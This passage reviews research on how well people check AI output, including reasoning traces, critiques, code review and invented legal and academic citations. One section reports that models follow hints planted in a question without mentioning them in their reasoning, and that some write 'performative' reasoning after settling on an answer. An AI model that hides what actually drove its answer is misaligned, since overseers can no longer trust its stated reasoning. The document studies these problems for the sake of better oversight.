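The length of the source also affects this choice. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), people answered questions about short or long videos, either alone or with an AI assistant. Some of them had an assistant designed to give misleading answers. People with the misleading assistant took 1.5 percent longer than people with no assistant when the videos were short, but finished 24.1 percent faster when the videos were long.

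The paper suggests that some people became suspicious and spent time checking the assistant's answers. A short video is quick to check, so this checking could cancel out the time that the assistant saved. A long video takes more effort to search, and people may have checked less of it or had more time to save. If they did check less, reviewers of reports could do the same and rely most on AI answers when the source is longest.

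### Experts judging short proposals

The people in most of these experiments were not experts in what they were checking. But in *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience to judge proposals in their own field. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, each of which set out a problem, research questions and a plan for studying them.

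Each proposal had only 200 to 250 words. The researchers first worked alone and had 90 minutes for 15 proposals, or six minutes each. Reading all 15 once at 238 wpm takes 13 to 16 minutes, which left more than an hour for thinking, rereading and writing comments. The researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, and Baig and colleagues used the scores to work out which of two proposals each researcher preferred.

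Two researchers judging the same pair of proposals agreed only 53 percent of the time, when chance alone would produce 50 percent. If one proposal in a pair is better, then whenever two researchers disagreed, one of them chose the worse proposal. The agreement rate does not measure how often they were right, because nobody knows which proposals would have led to better research.

The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs for an hour and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared the new scores with those of researchers who had not been in the same discussion. Agreement across all judgements was 49 percent, so discussion alone did not help. Agreement reached 68 percent only for judgements in which a researcher reported strong confidence. That figure is based on 65 comparisons and could be off by about 11 points either way.

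For the finished benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only confident judgements in which the two proposals' scores differed by at least two points. They also capped how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that experienced researchers agree with the chosen answers 77 percent of the time, while Claude Fable 5, the best AI model they tested, agreed 60 percent of the time. The human figure is for pairs chosen partly because one researcher had a clear preference, whereas a reviewer at work also has to decide the unclear cases.

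Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and used an AI model to sort the reasons for disagreement:

| Reason for disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work | 23% |
| Different views on how much importance, practicality and novelty should count | 21% |
| One researcher had misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
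| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| It was unclear how far the proposal answered the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

Misreading and confusing text account for 23 percent of the disagreements, a surprisingly large share for experts who had plenty of time to read 250 words. Slower or more careful reading might have prevented some of these. But differences in knowledge, expectations and values account for 53 percent. A researcher who doubts that a technique will work can't find out by rereading the proposal.

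The researchers might still have agreed more if they had had more time to think. In the online discussion of *TASTE*, one reader calculated that each proposal got about ten minutes, including the conversation, and argued that this was too little to form a considered opinion. It seems that more time could settle some of the disagreements, since a researcher could use an extra hour to search for earlier work, for example, or ask a specialist.

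Reviewers would spend this extra time investigating. According to *Managing Verification Debt* (2026), a paper on using AI in research, reviewers cannot tell from the length of an AI contribution how long it will take to evaluate. The time depends on how new the contribution is, what evidence is available, how much the researcher knows and how serious a mistake would be. Each proposal in *TASTE* takes about a minute to read. But the researchers were judging the proposals as possible four-month projects for two people, and carrying out a project might be the only way to learn whether its technique works.

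## Experiments in which people read AI reasoning traces

The explanations and proposals that people checked in limited time were finished texts written for a reader. A reasoning trace is unedited working, but a reviewer may still want to read it because it can contain a visible wrong step that can't be detected from the final answer.

### How a trace differs from an edited text

*ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) describes how a trace from DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, usually proceeds. The model restates the problem, works out a first answer and, in most cases, goes back over that answer, sometimes several times, before settling on a final one. It marks changes of direction with stock phrases, writing "Wait" when it stops to reconsider, "Alternatively" when it tries another method, and a remark about a dead end when it gives up on one.

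One example is a school problem about Betty, who wants a wallet that costs $100. She has half the money, her parents give her $15 and her grandparents give her $30. The model soon calculates that she needs another $5. It then redoes the sums, rereads the problem, sets up an equation that also gives $5 and rereads the problem again.

Rechecking of this kind can take up most of a trace. In the three traces from Felder and colleagues' experiment, it made up 46, 65 and 88 percent of the steps. The trace with 88 percent was for a question that only required subtracting 1410 from 1422.

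*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) lists length, repetition and backtracking as measurable features that make traces harder to read. *Scientific American* readers never had to deal with repetition or abandoned attempts, because an editor would have cut them. Unlike length and repetition, backtracking interrupts the argument, so a reader who has followed every sentence so far may have to discard part of what she has understood.

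Regular users make similar complaints. In *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026), nine experienced users of reasoning models read a trace that contained errors and answered an online survey about it. Three complained that the trace was too long or had no summary, and four said they couldn't connect its conclusions to its premises. Nine people are too few to show how common these problems are, but they were more used to reading traces than most reviewers would be.

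### What a skimmer has to go on

People who skim articles rely on headings and links, and spend more time on the beginnings of passages. A raw trace usually has no headings or links, and its opening lines repeat a question the reviewer already knows. The answer comes at the end, but the step that determined it could be anywhere in the trace.

A reviewer can search for stock phrases such as "Wait" or "Alternatively" and find many of the places where the model changed direction, but these phrases don't show which changes mattered. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a geometry problem, in which the model began two sentences with "Alternatively, maybe". In the first, it wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and in the second, that its error might be in the coordinates of point A.

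Du and colleagues measured the effect of each step by restarting the model many times from just before the step and from just after it, and counting how often it reached the same final answer. The first of these two sentences made no difference. The second led the model to find a wrong sign, and raised the probability of reaching that answer from about 52 to 94 percent. A skimmer with time to read only one of them would have had little reason to choose the second.

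Confident wording is also a poor guide to whether a claim is supported. One of Chen and colleagues' test users examined a trace about baseball statistics in which the model first gave a figure and marked it as uncertain. Later steps repeated the figure as fact, although the model had found no new evidence. Someone who read only those later steps would have missed the warning. The same trace gathered facts about another player, Roy White, then dropped him without making the comparison that the question required.

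If people skim traces as Duggan and Payne's students skimmed articles, they will leave a passage once they stop learning much from it. They could skip ahead during the third recheck of the same sum, just before the model finds its mistake. One of the nine survey respondents instead looked for errors in the repetitive parts, taking repetition as a sign that the model was having difficulty. Others started with the plan, or with the main assumptions and results. No controlled experiment has tested any of these methods, so it is unclear which one a reviewer with ten minutes should choose.

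### Finding errors in short chains of reasoning

Most experiments on error detection use reasoning that is much shorter and tidier than a real trace. The largest, *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), gave each of 800 people one item to judge: a picture and a description of a social situation, a verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable, and a chain of reasoning that led to the verdict. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, had written the original chains on request.

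Park and colleagues checked that the original chains were sound, then edited most of them to introduce one of three kinds of error. An omission removed a premise or step that the conclusion needed. A contradiction made the chain inconsistent, for example by negating an earlier claim. A hallucination added a detail that appeared in neither the picture nor the description. Participants said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

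| Type of chain | People who reported an error | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|
| No error | 15.5% | |
| Omission | 39.4% | 0.75 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 1.51 |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 1.44 |

The d′ values use a false-alarm rate of 15.5 percent, the share of people who reported an error in a sound chain. By this measure, people were about half as sensitive to omissions as to the other errors. Contradictions and invented details appear on the page, but a reader can notice a missing premise only by working out what the argument needs.

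Park and colleagues acknowledge that some readers may also have noticed a gap but considered the missing step too obvious to state, in which case 39.4 percent understates how often people noticed the gap. But people who didn't report an error mostly responded as if there were none. They rated their agreement with the verdict at 4.08 out of 7, close to the 4.21 for sound chains, while those who reported the error gave 3.30. The nearest equivalent to a false approval in this experiment was a person missing the error and also giving a high rating for agreement or trust, which happened in 27.5 percent of the omission cases.

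Park and colleagues also varied the tone of the chains, using words such as "might" and "perhaps" in some and "definitely" and "clear" in others. The share of people who reported an error was 50.4 percent with a hedged tone, 47.0 percent with a neutral tone and 40.5 percent with a confident tone. The researchers conclude that confidence suppresses scrutiny. These figures are well below the 58 percent average for the three kinds of faulty chain, so they appear to include the sound chains as well. A confident tone may therefore have made people less willing to report any error, and not only worse at spotting real ones, but a reviewer would let more errors through in either case.

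AI models also missed omissions more often than contradictions. Six models found between 30 and 68 percent of the omissions, compared with 70 to 94 percent of the contradictions. Asking a model specifically about missing premises raised its detection rate to 90 percent, but it then also reported errors in half of the sound chains. Omissions were also the most common error in the six models' own unedited explanations. A second model may therefore help least with omissions, which are the errors a human reader is most likely to miss.

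### Whether a better layout helps

People do better on simple arithmetic, where they can check each step themselves. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues had 125 people each check ten solutions to school maths problems (*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, 2025). The solutions had four to seven steps and came from a pool of 500, of which 450 contained an error. With plain text, people detected 73.5 percent of the errors and averaged 65 seconds per solution.

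Other participants saw the same reasoning in one of three interactive layouts, either as text that appeared one step at a time with the numbers in matching colours, as lines of simple code, or as a diagram. They detected between 81 and 86 percent of the errors and took 58 to 60 seconds. The layouts made checking faster and more accurate than plain text did. Readers with plain text missed more than a quarter of the errors, although the solutions were short and they had been asked to judge whether each one was correct.

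In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) had 50 people compare six formats for reasoning of about four steps. Plain step-by-step text came out best. Readers picked the faulty step in 95.5 percent of the plain traces that had an error, and reported an error in 7.7 percent of those that had none. In the format most often named as a favourite, the model set out a plan before carrying it out. Readers of that format picked the faulty step only 57.1 percent of the time and reported an error in 19.2 percent of the correct traces.

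Zhou and colleagues kept the steps and improved how the screen displayed them, while Lim and colleagues had the model write a different text for each format. A plan gives the reader more text to compare, and it can look orderly even when a step is wrong. Each format in the second experiment also received only 50 judgements, split between faulty and correct traces, so some of the differences could be due to chance. Still, the results suggest that a reviewer's preference for a format is weak evidence that it helps her find errors.

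Lim and colleagues also asked readers which step led most directly to the final answer. Agreement between readers ranged from 0.11 to 0.37 depending on the format, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. If people agreed so little on the key step among four, they will probably find it harder to agree among several hundred.

### Full traces and summaries

A summary removes the repetition, and most commercial products show customers only a summary of the reasoning. People find summaries easier to read. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, showed one group of 25 people full DeepSeek-R1 traces and another group summaries of under 100 words. On a five-point scale, readers rated their ability to follow each step at 3.46 for the full traces and 4.54 for the summaries. They rated mental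 demand at 4.65 for the full traces and 2.87 for the summaries.

Readers also rated the summaries higher than the full traces for having no major gaps or missing steps (4.54 against 3.33). But summaries leave out most of the trace by design, so the high rating is consistent with how rarely people noticed the omissions in Park and colleagues' study.

Easier reading does not necessarily lead to better judgement. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave people with a high-school education eight hard problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, each with DeepSeek-R1's answer. Half the answers were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each answer they correctly judged to be right or wrong. Each of the five groups had 25 people and saw something different alongside the answers.

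| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% |
| Full trace | 75% | 54% |
| Summary of the trace | 66% | 51% |
| Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

People who saw the full trace accepted more of the right answers than people who saw only the answer, but no fewer of the wrong ones. People who saw the summary accepted slightly fewer of both. Each percentage comes from about 100 judgements, so even the nine-point gap between the full trace and the summary on right answers could be due to chance. The results are not good evidence that either version helps people reject wrong answers. People who saw arguments on both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers, as in Si and colleagues' experiment with Wikipedia claims.

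Palod and colleagues expected a session to last about 20 minutes, or two and a half minutes per problem. At 238 wpm, a person can read about 600 words in that time. If these traces were as long as those that reasoning models usually write for hard problems, most people can't have read them in full. The result may therefore reflect glancing at long traces more than reading them closely. Participants were probably also limited by a lack of knowledge, because Palod and colleagues deliberately chose people who would struggle to solve the problems.

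Participants' ratings of the explanations support the idea that a messy trace is a warning sign. They said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. When they found the full trace helpful, they accepted 87 percent of the answers, and 56 percent of their judgements were correct. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36 percent of the answers, and 67 percent of their judgements were correct. Most of the answers that followed these unhelpful traces were wrong, so people did better by distrusting reasoning they couldn't follow. Distrusting confusing traces would be risky elsewhere, since a correct answer to a hard problem may also have one.

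Reviewers can also be given a summary alongside the original. Felder and colleagues built displays that divide a trace into labelled phases, with a short summary of each and the full text a few clicks away. They tested two versions against the raw text with 18 people, who each used all three and had no time limit. One participant compared the raw trace to "a book without chapters". People wrote better summaries of the model's approach with the displays, scoring a median of 1.5 out of 2, compared with 1 for the raw text. When they used the raw text, their estimates of how much of the trace was rechecking were typically off by about 15 percentage points.

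The displays brought no such gain when people judged whether the final answer was correct. With the raw trace, 17 of 18 were right, compared with 17 and 16 with the two displays, and they took about as long in all three conditions. The problems were easy enough to solve without the trace, so the experiment couldn't have shown much improvement. It shows that the displays improved comprehension, but not whether they would help readers verify answers to problems they can't solve themselves.

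### A tool for tracing errors through long traces

Chen and colleagues responded to their survey by building ReasonDiag, which looks for errors in a trace and shows how they spread. The software splits the trace into sentences and sets aside those that contain nothing to check, such as "Let us consider this approach". A model identifies which earlier sentences each remaining sentence depends on. The software then searches the web for evidence about factual claims, and translates the reasoning into formulas so that a logic program can test whether each conclusion follows from its premises.

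The reader sees the whole trace as a line of small circles, with red arcs running from each suspected error to the later steps that rely on it. Clicking on a step shows its premises and the evidence against it. One user, a mathematics student, examined a 97-step trace about a subtraction puzzle. She started from the final answer and followed the red arcs back to the step where the model failed to take one from the thousands column. She didn't need to read the steps in between, an advantage that skimming plain text can't offer.

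This only works if the software marks the right steps. Chen and colleagues tested it on 13 traces with 2,030 sentences, of which 42 percent contained nothing to check. The software found about 80 percent of the errors human annotators had marked, but only 31 percent of its warnings were correct. In a trace with ten errors, it would find about eight and give roughly 18 false warnings. Chen and colleagues accept the false warnings because a reader can dismiss them one at a time, while a missed error might make the reader go back through the whole text.

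Sixteen people then used ReasonDiag on two traces and rated it 6.25 out of 7 on average for locating wrong steps. They gave it a lower rating, 5.44, for how clearly it showed errors spreading, and one said that many crossing lines made it impossible to see which steps were connected. Chen and colleagues did not compare the tool with plain text, and they report ratings and interviews but not how many errors people found. The tool may well save time on long traces, but this evaluation can't show how much, or whether its users approve fewer wrong answers.

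### Guessing which steps the model relied on

Readers of a trace form a story about how one step led to another. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether that story matches what the model does. They took traces that the open models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 had written for 15 simple maths problems. They chose a sentence, deleted only one earlier sentence and had the model write the chosen sentence again. If the new version had a different meaning, the chosen sentence depended on the deleted one. The model always picked its most likely next words, so random variation couldn't explain a change.

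Eighty people with university degrees each answered 50 questions based on these tests. Each question showed the trace up to the chosen sentence and marked four earlier sentences. Participants had to pick the one whose deletion would change the chosen sentence. As a hint, they saw how the changed sentence would begin.

In one question, the chosen sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The sentence that mattered to it was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Deleting an earlier sentence that gave the distance of each sprint had no effect, although that sentence looked like the obvious source.

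On average, people chose correctly 29 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. The best person scored 48 percent. People who were familiar with reasoning traces, or who had a scientific or technical background, did no better than the others. People spent an average of 52 seconds on each question, and taking longer didn't help. When at least half of the participants agreed on an answer, it was right only about 40 percent of the time. Scores were 38 percent for DeepSeek-R1 and 21 percent for Qwen3, the latter slightly worse than guessing.

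The test has a narrow definition of dependence. The distance of each sprint was also in the original problem, so the model still had it after Levy and colleagues deleted the sentence that repeated it. Because traces are so repetitive, deleting one copy of a fact will often have no effect even if the model uses that fact. A deletion could also change the next sentence without changing the final answer. The result therefore shows that people can't tell from reading which sentences influenced the model, and that more reading time is unlikely to fix this. It doesn't show that they misunderstand the arithmetic.

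### When the trace leaves out what produced the answer

Researchers call a reasoning trace faithful if it shows what led the model to its answer. A trace may omit this, and then even a perfect reader cannot learn it from the trace. Du and colleagues cite experiments from 2023 and 2025 in which researchers put a hint about the answer into the question. Models often followed the hint without mentioning it in their reasoning. Du and colleagues also cite research that found "performative" reasoning, in which a model keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer.

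Du and colleagues' measurements suggest that much of a trace can have little effect on the outcome. They tested a small version of Qwen3 on maths problems with its reasoning mode switched on. In 61 percent of its responses, the model was already more likely than not at the first step to reach the correct answer, and this remained true at every later step. They also asked AI models to identify the important steps from the text. The more capable models did better than a simple baseline but scored far below the best score the measurements allowed.

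More time or a clearer layout may help a reviewer find a wrong step in the trace, but neither will show her an influence that the model never wrote down. How much this matters depends on what she wants to know. If the manager wants to check a saving of 12 percent, she can test the calculation in the trace against the suppliers' quotes, and it can be valid whether or not the model relied on it. If she wants to know why the model preferred one supplier, she has to trust that the trace gives the real reason.

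Du and colleagues cite evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model could not get the answer without it. In their own tests, responses to the hardest maths problems almost always contained at least one step that clearly changed the likely answer, while responses to easy problems contained such a step less often. A reviewer may therefore learn more from the trace of a long calculation than from the trace of a judgement that the model could have made without writing anything down.

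## Records and surveys of review at work

Workplace records show how people review when they have other duties and often nobody checks their approvals. In the experiments on checking AI reasoning, participants had a single task and the researchers knew the right answers. Workplace records rarely show how many errors reviewers miss. The most detailed records come from software companies, whose tools log every change, who approved it and when.

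### Lines of code per hour

Programmers measured the speed of review long before AI wrote code. They usually count lines of code per hour.

The best-known figures come from Cisco, where 50 developers reviewed every change to a conferencing product over ten months, ending in May 2006. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* summarises 2,500 reviews and recommends reviewing 200 to 400 lines of code at a time, at no more than 400 to 500 lines an hour, and stopping after 60 to 90 minutes. Faster reviewers found fewer defects per thousand lines. Above 450 lines an hour, their defect rate was below average in 87 percent of cases, according to a passage from the study quoted on the programmer Mike Conley's blog.

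Smart Bear, which made the review software that Cisco used, analysed the data. Its article also says to expect about 15 defects per hour of review. If reviewers found defects at that rate whatever their speed, the number per thousand lines would have to fall as they went faster:

15 defects an hour ÷ 400 lines an hour × 1,000 = 37.5 defects per thousand lines

15 defects an hour ÷ 1,000 lines an hour × 1,000 = 15 defects per thousand lines

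On this reading, the number of defects a reviewer finds depends on the hours she spends, regardless of how many lines she covers. But causation could also run the other way, because writing up each defect takes time and code with many defects therefore takes longer to review.

A result from Cisco shows that a low defect count is hard to interpret. In about 15 percent of the reviews, the authors had added explanatory notes to their code before review, and reviewers found almost no defects in it. The authors may have fixed their own mistakes while writing the notes, or the notes may have stopped reviewers from thinking for themselves. Smart Bear examined 300 of these reviews and favoured the first explanation, because many reviewers had argued with the notes or looked at other parts of the code.

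Stronger evidence comes from the Personal Software Process, a method in which programmers review their own designs and code and record their time, the defects they find and the defects that turn up later. Researchers can use these records to estimate what share of the defects a review caught. Programmers reviewing at 200 lines an hour or slower found nearly two thirds of the defects in designs and more than half of those in code. Review speed still mattered after the analysis allowed for differences in ability.

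At 200 lines an hour, a reviewer has 18 seconds for each line, far longer than it takes to read one. Reviewers must spend most of that time working out what the code does and whether it is right. Even so, programmers missed a large share of the defects in their own code.

### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a target of doubling their output within a year by using AI. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues can review before they become part of the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

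| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that a person approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests roughly tripled, but the number of people reviewing them grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled.

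The older inspection rates help explain why. The average number of lines each developer changed per month rose from 5,246 to 12,505. At 200 lines an hour, a colleague would have needed about 26 hours to review one developer's monthly output before the target and about 63 hours by April 2026. These totals include some generated files that nobody would read line by line, but the increase is still far too large for reviewers to absorb by working slightly faster.

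The company kept up mainly by having people comment on a smaller share of changes. He and colleagues found that changes which received a written human comment were merged no faster than before. In 2026, one in ten of these took more than about 73 hours from first commit to merging, compared with about 63 hours before volumes rose. The overall delay fell because more changes were merged without a written human comment.

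A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it carefully and found nothing wrong. Reviewers don't seem to have paid less attention to changes because AI wrote them. After adjusting for size, changes labelled as AI-written were about as likely to receive a human review as other changes by the same author in the same month, and they received about 9 percent more comments.

### Why reverts miss errors

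Human review became much lighter at this company, but the share of changes that developers later undid fell slightly. This is good evidence that quality did not suddenly collapse, but weaker evidence that reviewers missed no more errors than before.

Developers revert a change only if someone notices a problem, traces it to that change and decides that undoing it is better than repairing it. They don't revert a change because of a security hole that nobody has found, or a fault that they fix with a new change. In two sets of code reviews from before AI coding tools, 75 percent of the defects that people found made the code harder to understand or modify but did not affect what the program visibly did. If reviewers stopped catching defects like these, the effect might appear only years later, as slower work.

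The share of reverts can also fall because the total number of changes has grown. Developers at the company made about 1.4 times as many reverts as before but about 1.8 times as many pull requests overall, according to estimates by He and colleagues.

The researchers also looked for bug fixes that followed AI-written changes. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within a week of an AI-written change than within a week of other changes. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there, which suggests busier developers more than faulty changes. The test doesn't count fixes by other people or show whether a fix was related to the earlier change.

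The AI reviewers may have caught many of the errors that people would have found, or human reviewers may never have caught many errors serious enough to cause a revert. More errors may also have got through without anyone noticing them yet. The company's records aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

In open-source projects, people differ widely in how much review their code receives. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80 percent of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when results were weighted by contributor, so a small number of prolific people may account for it.

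Among "fleet operators", who run many AI agents at once, the share of changes that colleagues reviewed fell below 30 percent. It was already only about half in early 2024, before the analysis could detect any AI use, so these people's working habits explain part of the low rate.

### Invented cases in court

AI models sometimes invent a legal case or research paper and cite it as real. Anyone can look up whether the source exists, so these errors give clearer evidence of whether people checked. In the first well-known example, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers in New York relied on cases ChatGPT made up, and the court fined them $5,000.

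The French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin keeps a public list, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of court decisions that deal with material hallucinated by AI. The list had 712 cases in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it had 2,184, according to Vaquill, a legal data company that downloaded it. Of these, about 1,490 were in the United States, where 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers.

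The number of American cases involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and had reached 361 by October 2026. These counts don't show how often lawyers fail to check, because nobody knows how many filings they wrote with AI. The list also includes only decisions in which a court discussed the problem, so it leaves out any invented case that nobody noticed.

Some invented cases got past the people judging the arguments. Charlotin lists a May 2026 decision in which Georgia's supreme court threw out a trial court's order, and names both a prosecutor and a judge as users of the invented material. In April 2026, a Québec court annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on authorities that did not exist.

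Looking up a case shows only whether it exists. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* distinguishes several kinds of false citation that need different checks, such as a reference that leads to a real case with a different name. Many entries in the database involve real cases that a party misdescribed. A reviewer can catch those only by reading the judgment and comparing it with the argument.

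### Invented papers in research

Expert reviewers have also missed invented citations. GPTZero, a company that makes AI-detection software, scanned 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, and people checked each citation the software flagged. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) reports that they found 100 invented citations in 53 of the papers, each of which had been read by three to five reviewers.

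Another audit, *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026), found a higher rate at NeurIPS. It identified at least two likely invented references in about one in twenty papers, both there and at USENIX Security, a computer security conference. The count included references with largely wrong author lists as well as references to papers that did not exist. Differences in software and definitions could explain much of the gap between 1 and 5 percent.

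Automated counts of fabricated citations can be badly wrong. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reports that software failed to verify 939 of 5,514 citations, but 78.5 percent of these failures came from errors in extracting the text and 16.4 percent from broken links. Only about 48 citations had no close match anywhere. Counts that people have confirmed are more reliable. The organisers of the ACL 2026 conference on language processing used software to flag suspicious references in accepted papers, then had experts check them. The experts confirmed citations to non-existent work in more than 100 papers. Reviewers had already caught many others at an earlier stage.

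In a much larger audit, *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to match 111 million references from 2.5 million papers to real publications. Typing errors and gaps in the databases had always left some references unmatched, so the researchers counted only the increase in unmatched references since AI models came into wide use. They estimate, without judging each reference, that four large collections of papers gained 146,932 invented citations in 2025. Of the invented citations they traced from biology preprints to the published versions, 85.3 percent remained after journal review.

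Close reading would not reliably reveal these citations, because a familiar name makes a false reference look right, much as Moses seems to belong on the Ark. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) describes one citation with a real title and the correct conference, but the listed authors were all wrong and all prominent in the field. Zhao and colleagues found that real researchers named in invented citations had published 68.8 percent more papers than those named in comparable real citations.

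These failures therefore show that people left out a check, but they are weak evidence of how well those people understood the papers. The papers that Zhao and colleagues examined averaged about 44 references, so looking them all up at 30 seconds each would take a reviewer 22 minutes per paper. Reviewers for ICLR (2026), another AI conference, wrote an average of 4.2 reviews each, so the check would add about an hour and a half to their work. Software can do most of this far more cheaply. Russinovich and colleagues scanned one conference for about four cents a paper.

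### Workload and fatigue

Surveys can show the reasons people give for skipping checks. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), Newman, Bird and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 others in July and August 2026. They asked survey respondents how often various problems occurred, and whether they had become more or less common since colleagues began writing code with AI.

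| Problem | At least half the time | More common now | Less common now |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| The reviewer felt pressure to go faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| The description left out needed context | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| The code was subtly wrong | 27% | 40% | 26% |
| The author could not explain a change | 24% | 49% | 26% |

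More than a third of these developers said that, at least half the time, they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to. In a smaller group of 322, 56 percent said that review drained them more than before, while 24 percent disagreed. One interviewee said of authors in a hurry that "they want an approval, they don't want a review".

AI has improved some things. More developers said that missing context had become less common than said it had become more common, perhaps because AI tools write fuller descriptions. But reviewers have lost a way to save time. One interviewee said he used to review code less rigorously when he knew its author usually wrote code that worked. Now he can't tell how much of a change the author wrote or understood, so he feels he must treat every change as if an intern had written it.

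Another interviewee described an AI-written change that fixed one problem in a mail program but would have broken the way people view mail almost all the time. The team noticed only after the change had gone into the shared code. The survey can't show how common such cases are, because respondents could report subtly wrong code only if they had noticed it.

Of the respondents who were asked, 78 percent said AI tools had improved the quality of their reviews and 68 percent said the tools had made reviewing faster. Yet people who used AI for review found it slightly harder to keep up than people who did not. Newman and colleagues suggest that heavy workloads lead people to adopt the tools. The tools may also help less than people think, since readers in experiments often misjudged how much they had understood.

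Only about 9 percent of the developers who received the survey answered it. Overloaded reviewers might have been especially keen to respond, or too busy. Respondents also had to remember how review felt before AI, and all of them worked for the same company.

Hallsworth, in *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, describes a Boston Consulting Group survey of 1,488 workers who use AI. Those who had to oversee AI closely reported 12 percent more mental fatigue. One manager recalled rereading the same material and doubting her own judgements more than usual.

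These workers may have been tired because of the oversight, or because people with demanding jobs tend to have more AI work to oversee. The survey also doesn't measure how many more errors a tired reviewer misses. To find out, researchers would need to give people similar material at different points in a working day and count the errors they catch.

### Errors that leave no record

In most workplace records, a correct approval and a false one look the same. If the manager approves ten AI reports in a month and nobody complains, all ten may have been right, or the company may be overpaying a supplier without knowing it. The *BMJ* trials avoided this problem by planting a known number of errors, and the citation audits did so by checking papers again after publication.

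Speed is also hard to interpret because reviewers choose how long to spend on each item, and they may go faster through simple changes than difficult ones. Suppose one reviewer has easy code with five defects per thousand lines. She reads 800 lines an hour and finds four of the five. A colleague has difficult code with 40 defects per thousand lines, reads 200 lines an hour and finds 20. The slower reviewer logs five times as many defects per thousand lines, even though he misses half the defects in his code and she misses only a fifth of those in hers.

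The same uncertainty applies to approvals without comment. Their increase at the company that doubled its output may have done little harm if experienced reviewers use them mainly for simple changes, but a lot if reviewers use them when they run out of time. An organisation could find out by having someone else thoroughly review a random sample of approved changes.

A second review also makes it possible to estimate how many errors both people missed. Suppose the first reviewer finds 12 errors in a report and the second, working separately, finds 10, of which 6 are the same. The second reviewer found 6 of the first one's 12 errors, or half. If she found half of all the errors, the report contains about 20:

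12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20

The first reviewer's detection rate would then be 60 percent, and about four errors would remain that neither reviewer found. The estimate is too low if some errors are hard for everyone to notice. For example, if the report leaves out delivery charges and neither reviewer notices, that error won't affect the calculation.

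## Trials of tools that help people check long texts

Two people who check the same report may both fail to notice that it leaves out delivery charges. Researchers have tried several tools that might help. Some direct the reader to part of a text. Others give her an argument to judge, change how the text is written, slow her down or have a computer do some of the checking. With all of them, she has to rely on something she hasn't checked herself.

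### Summaries and selected passages

The simplest aids reduce how much a reviewer has to read. In the experiments on AI answers and reasoning traces, selected passages worked as well as a whole document. Summaries made reasoning easier to follow but did not clearly help people reject wrong answers.

A reviewer who reads only a summary has to trust that it is accurate, and if she reads only selected passages, she has to trust that they leave out nothing important. Highlighting the passages in the full text lets her read the lines around them.

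### Critiques written by a model

A critique points out a particular fault in a text, and confirming a fault is usually easier than finding it. If a model's critique is that the supplier report ignores delivery charges, the manager can check this against the quotes within minutes.

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues tested this idea at OpenAI in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). They trained a model to summarise one aspect of a passage and to criticise such summaries. One passage was a story about a quiet king who turns out to be a character in the video game Minecraft. The summary placed the story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that it should have mentioned the game.

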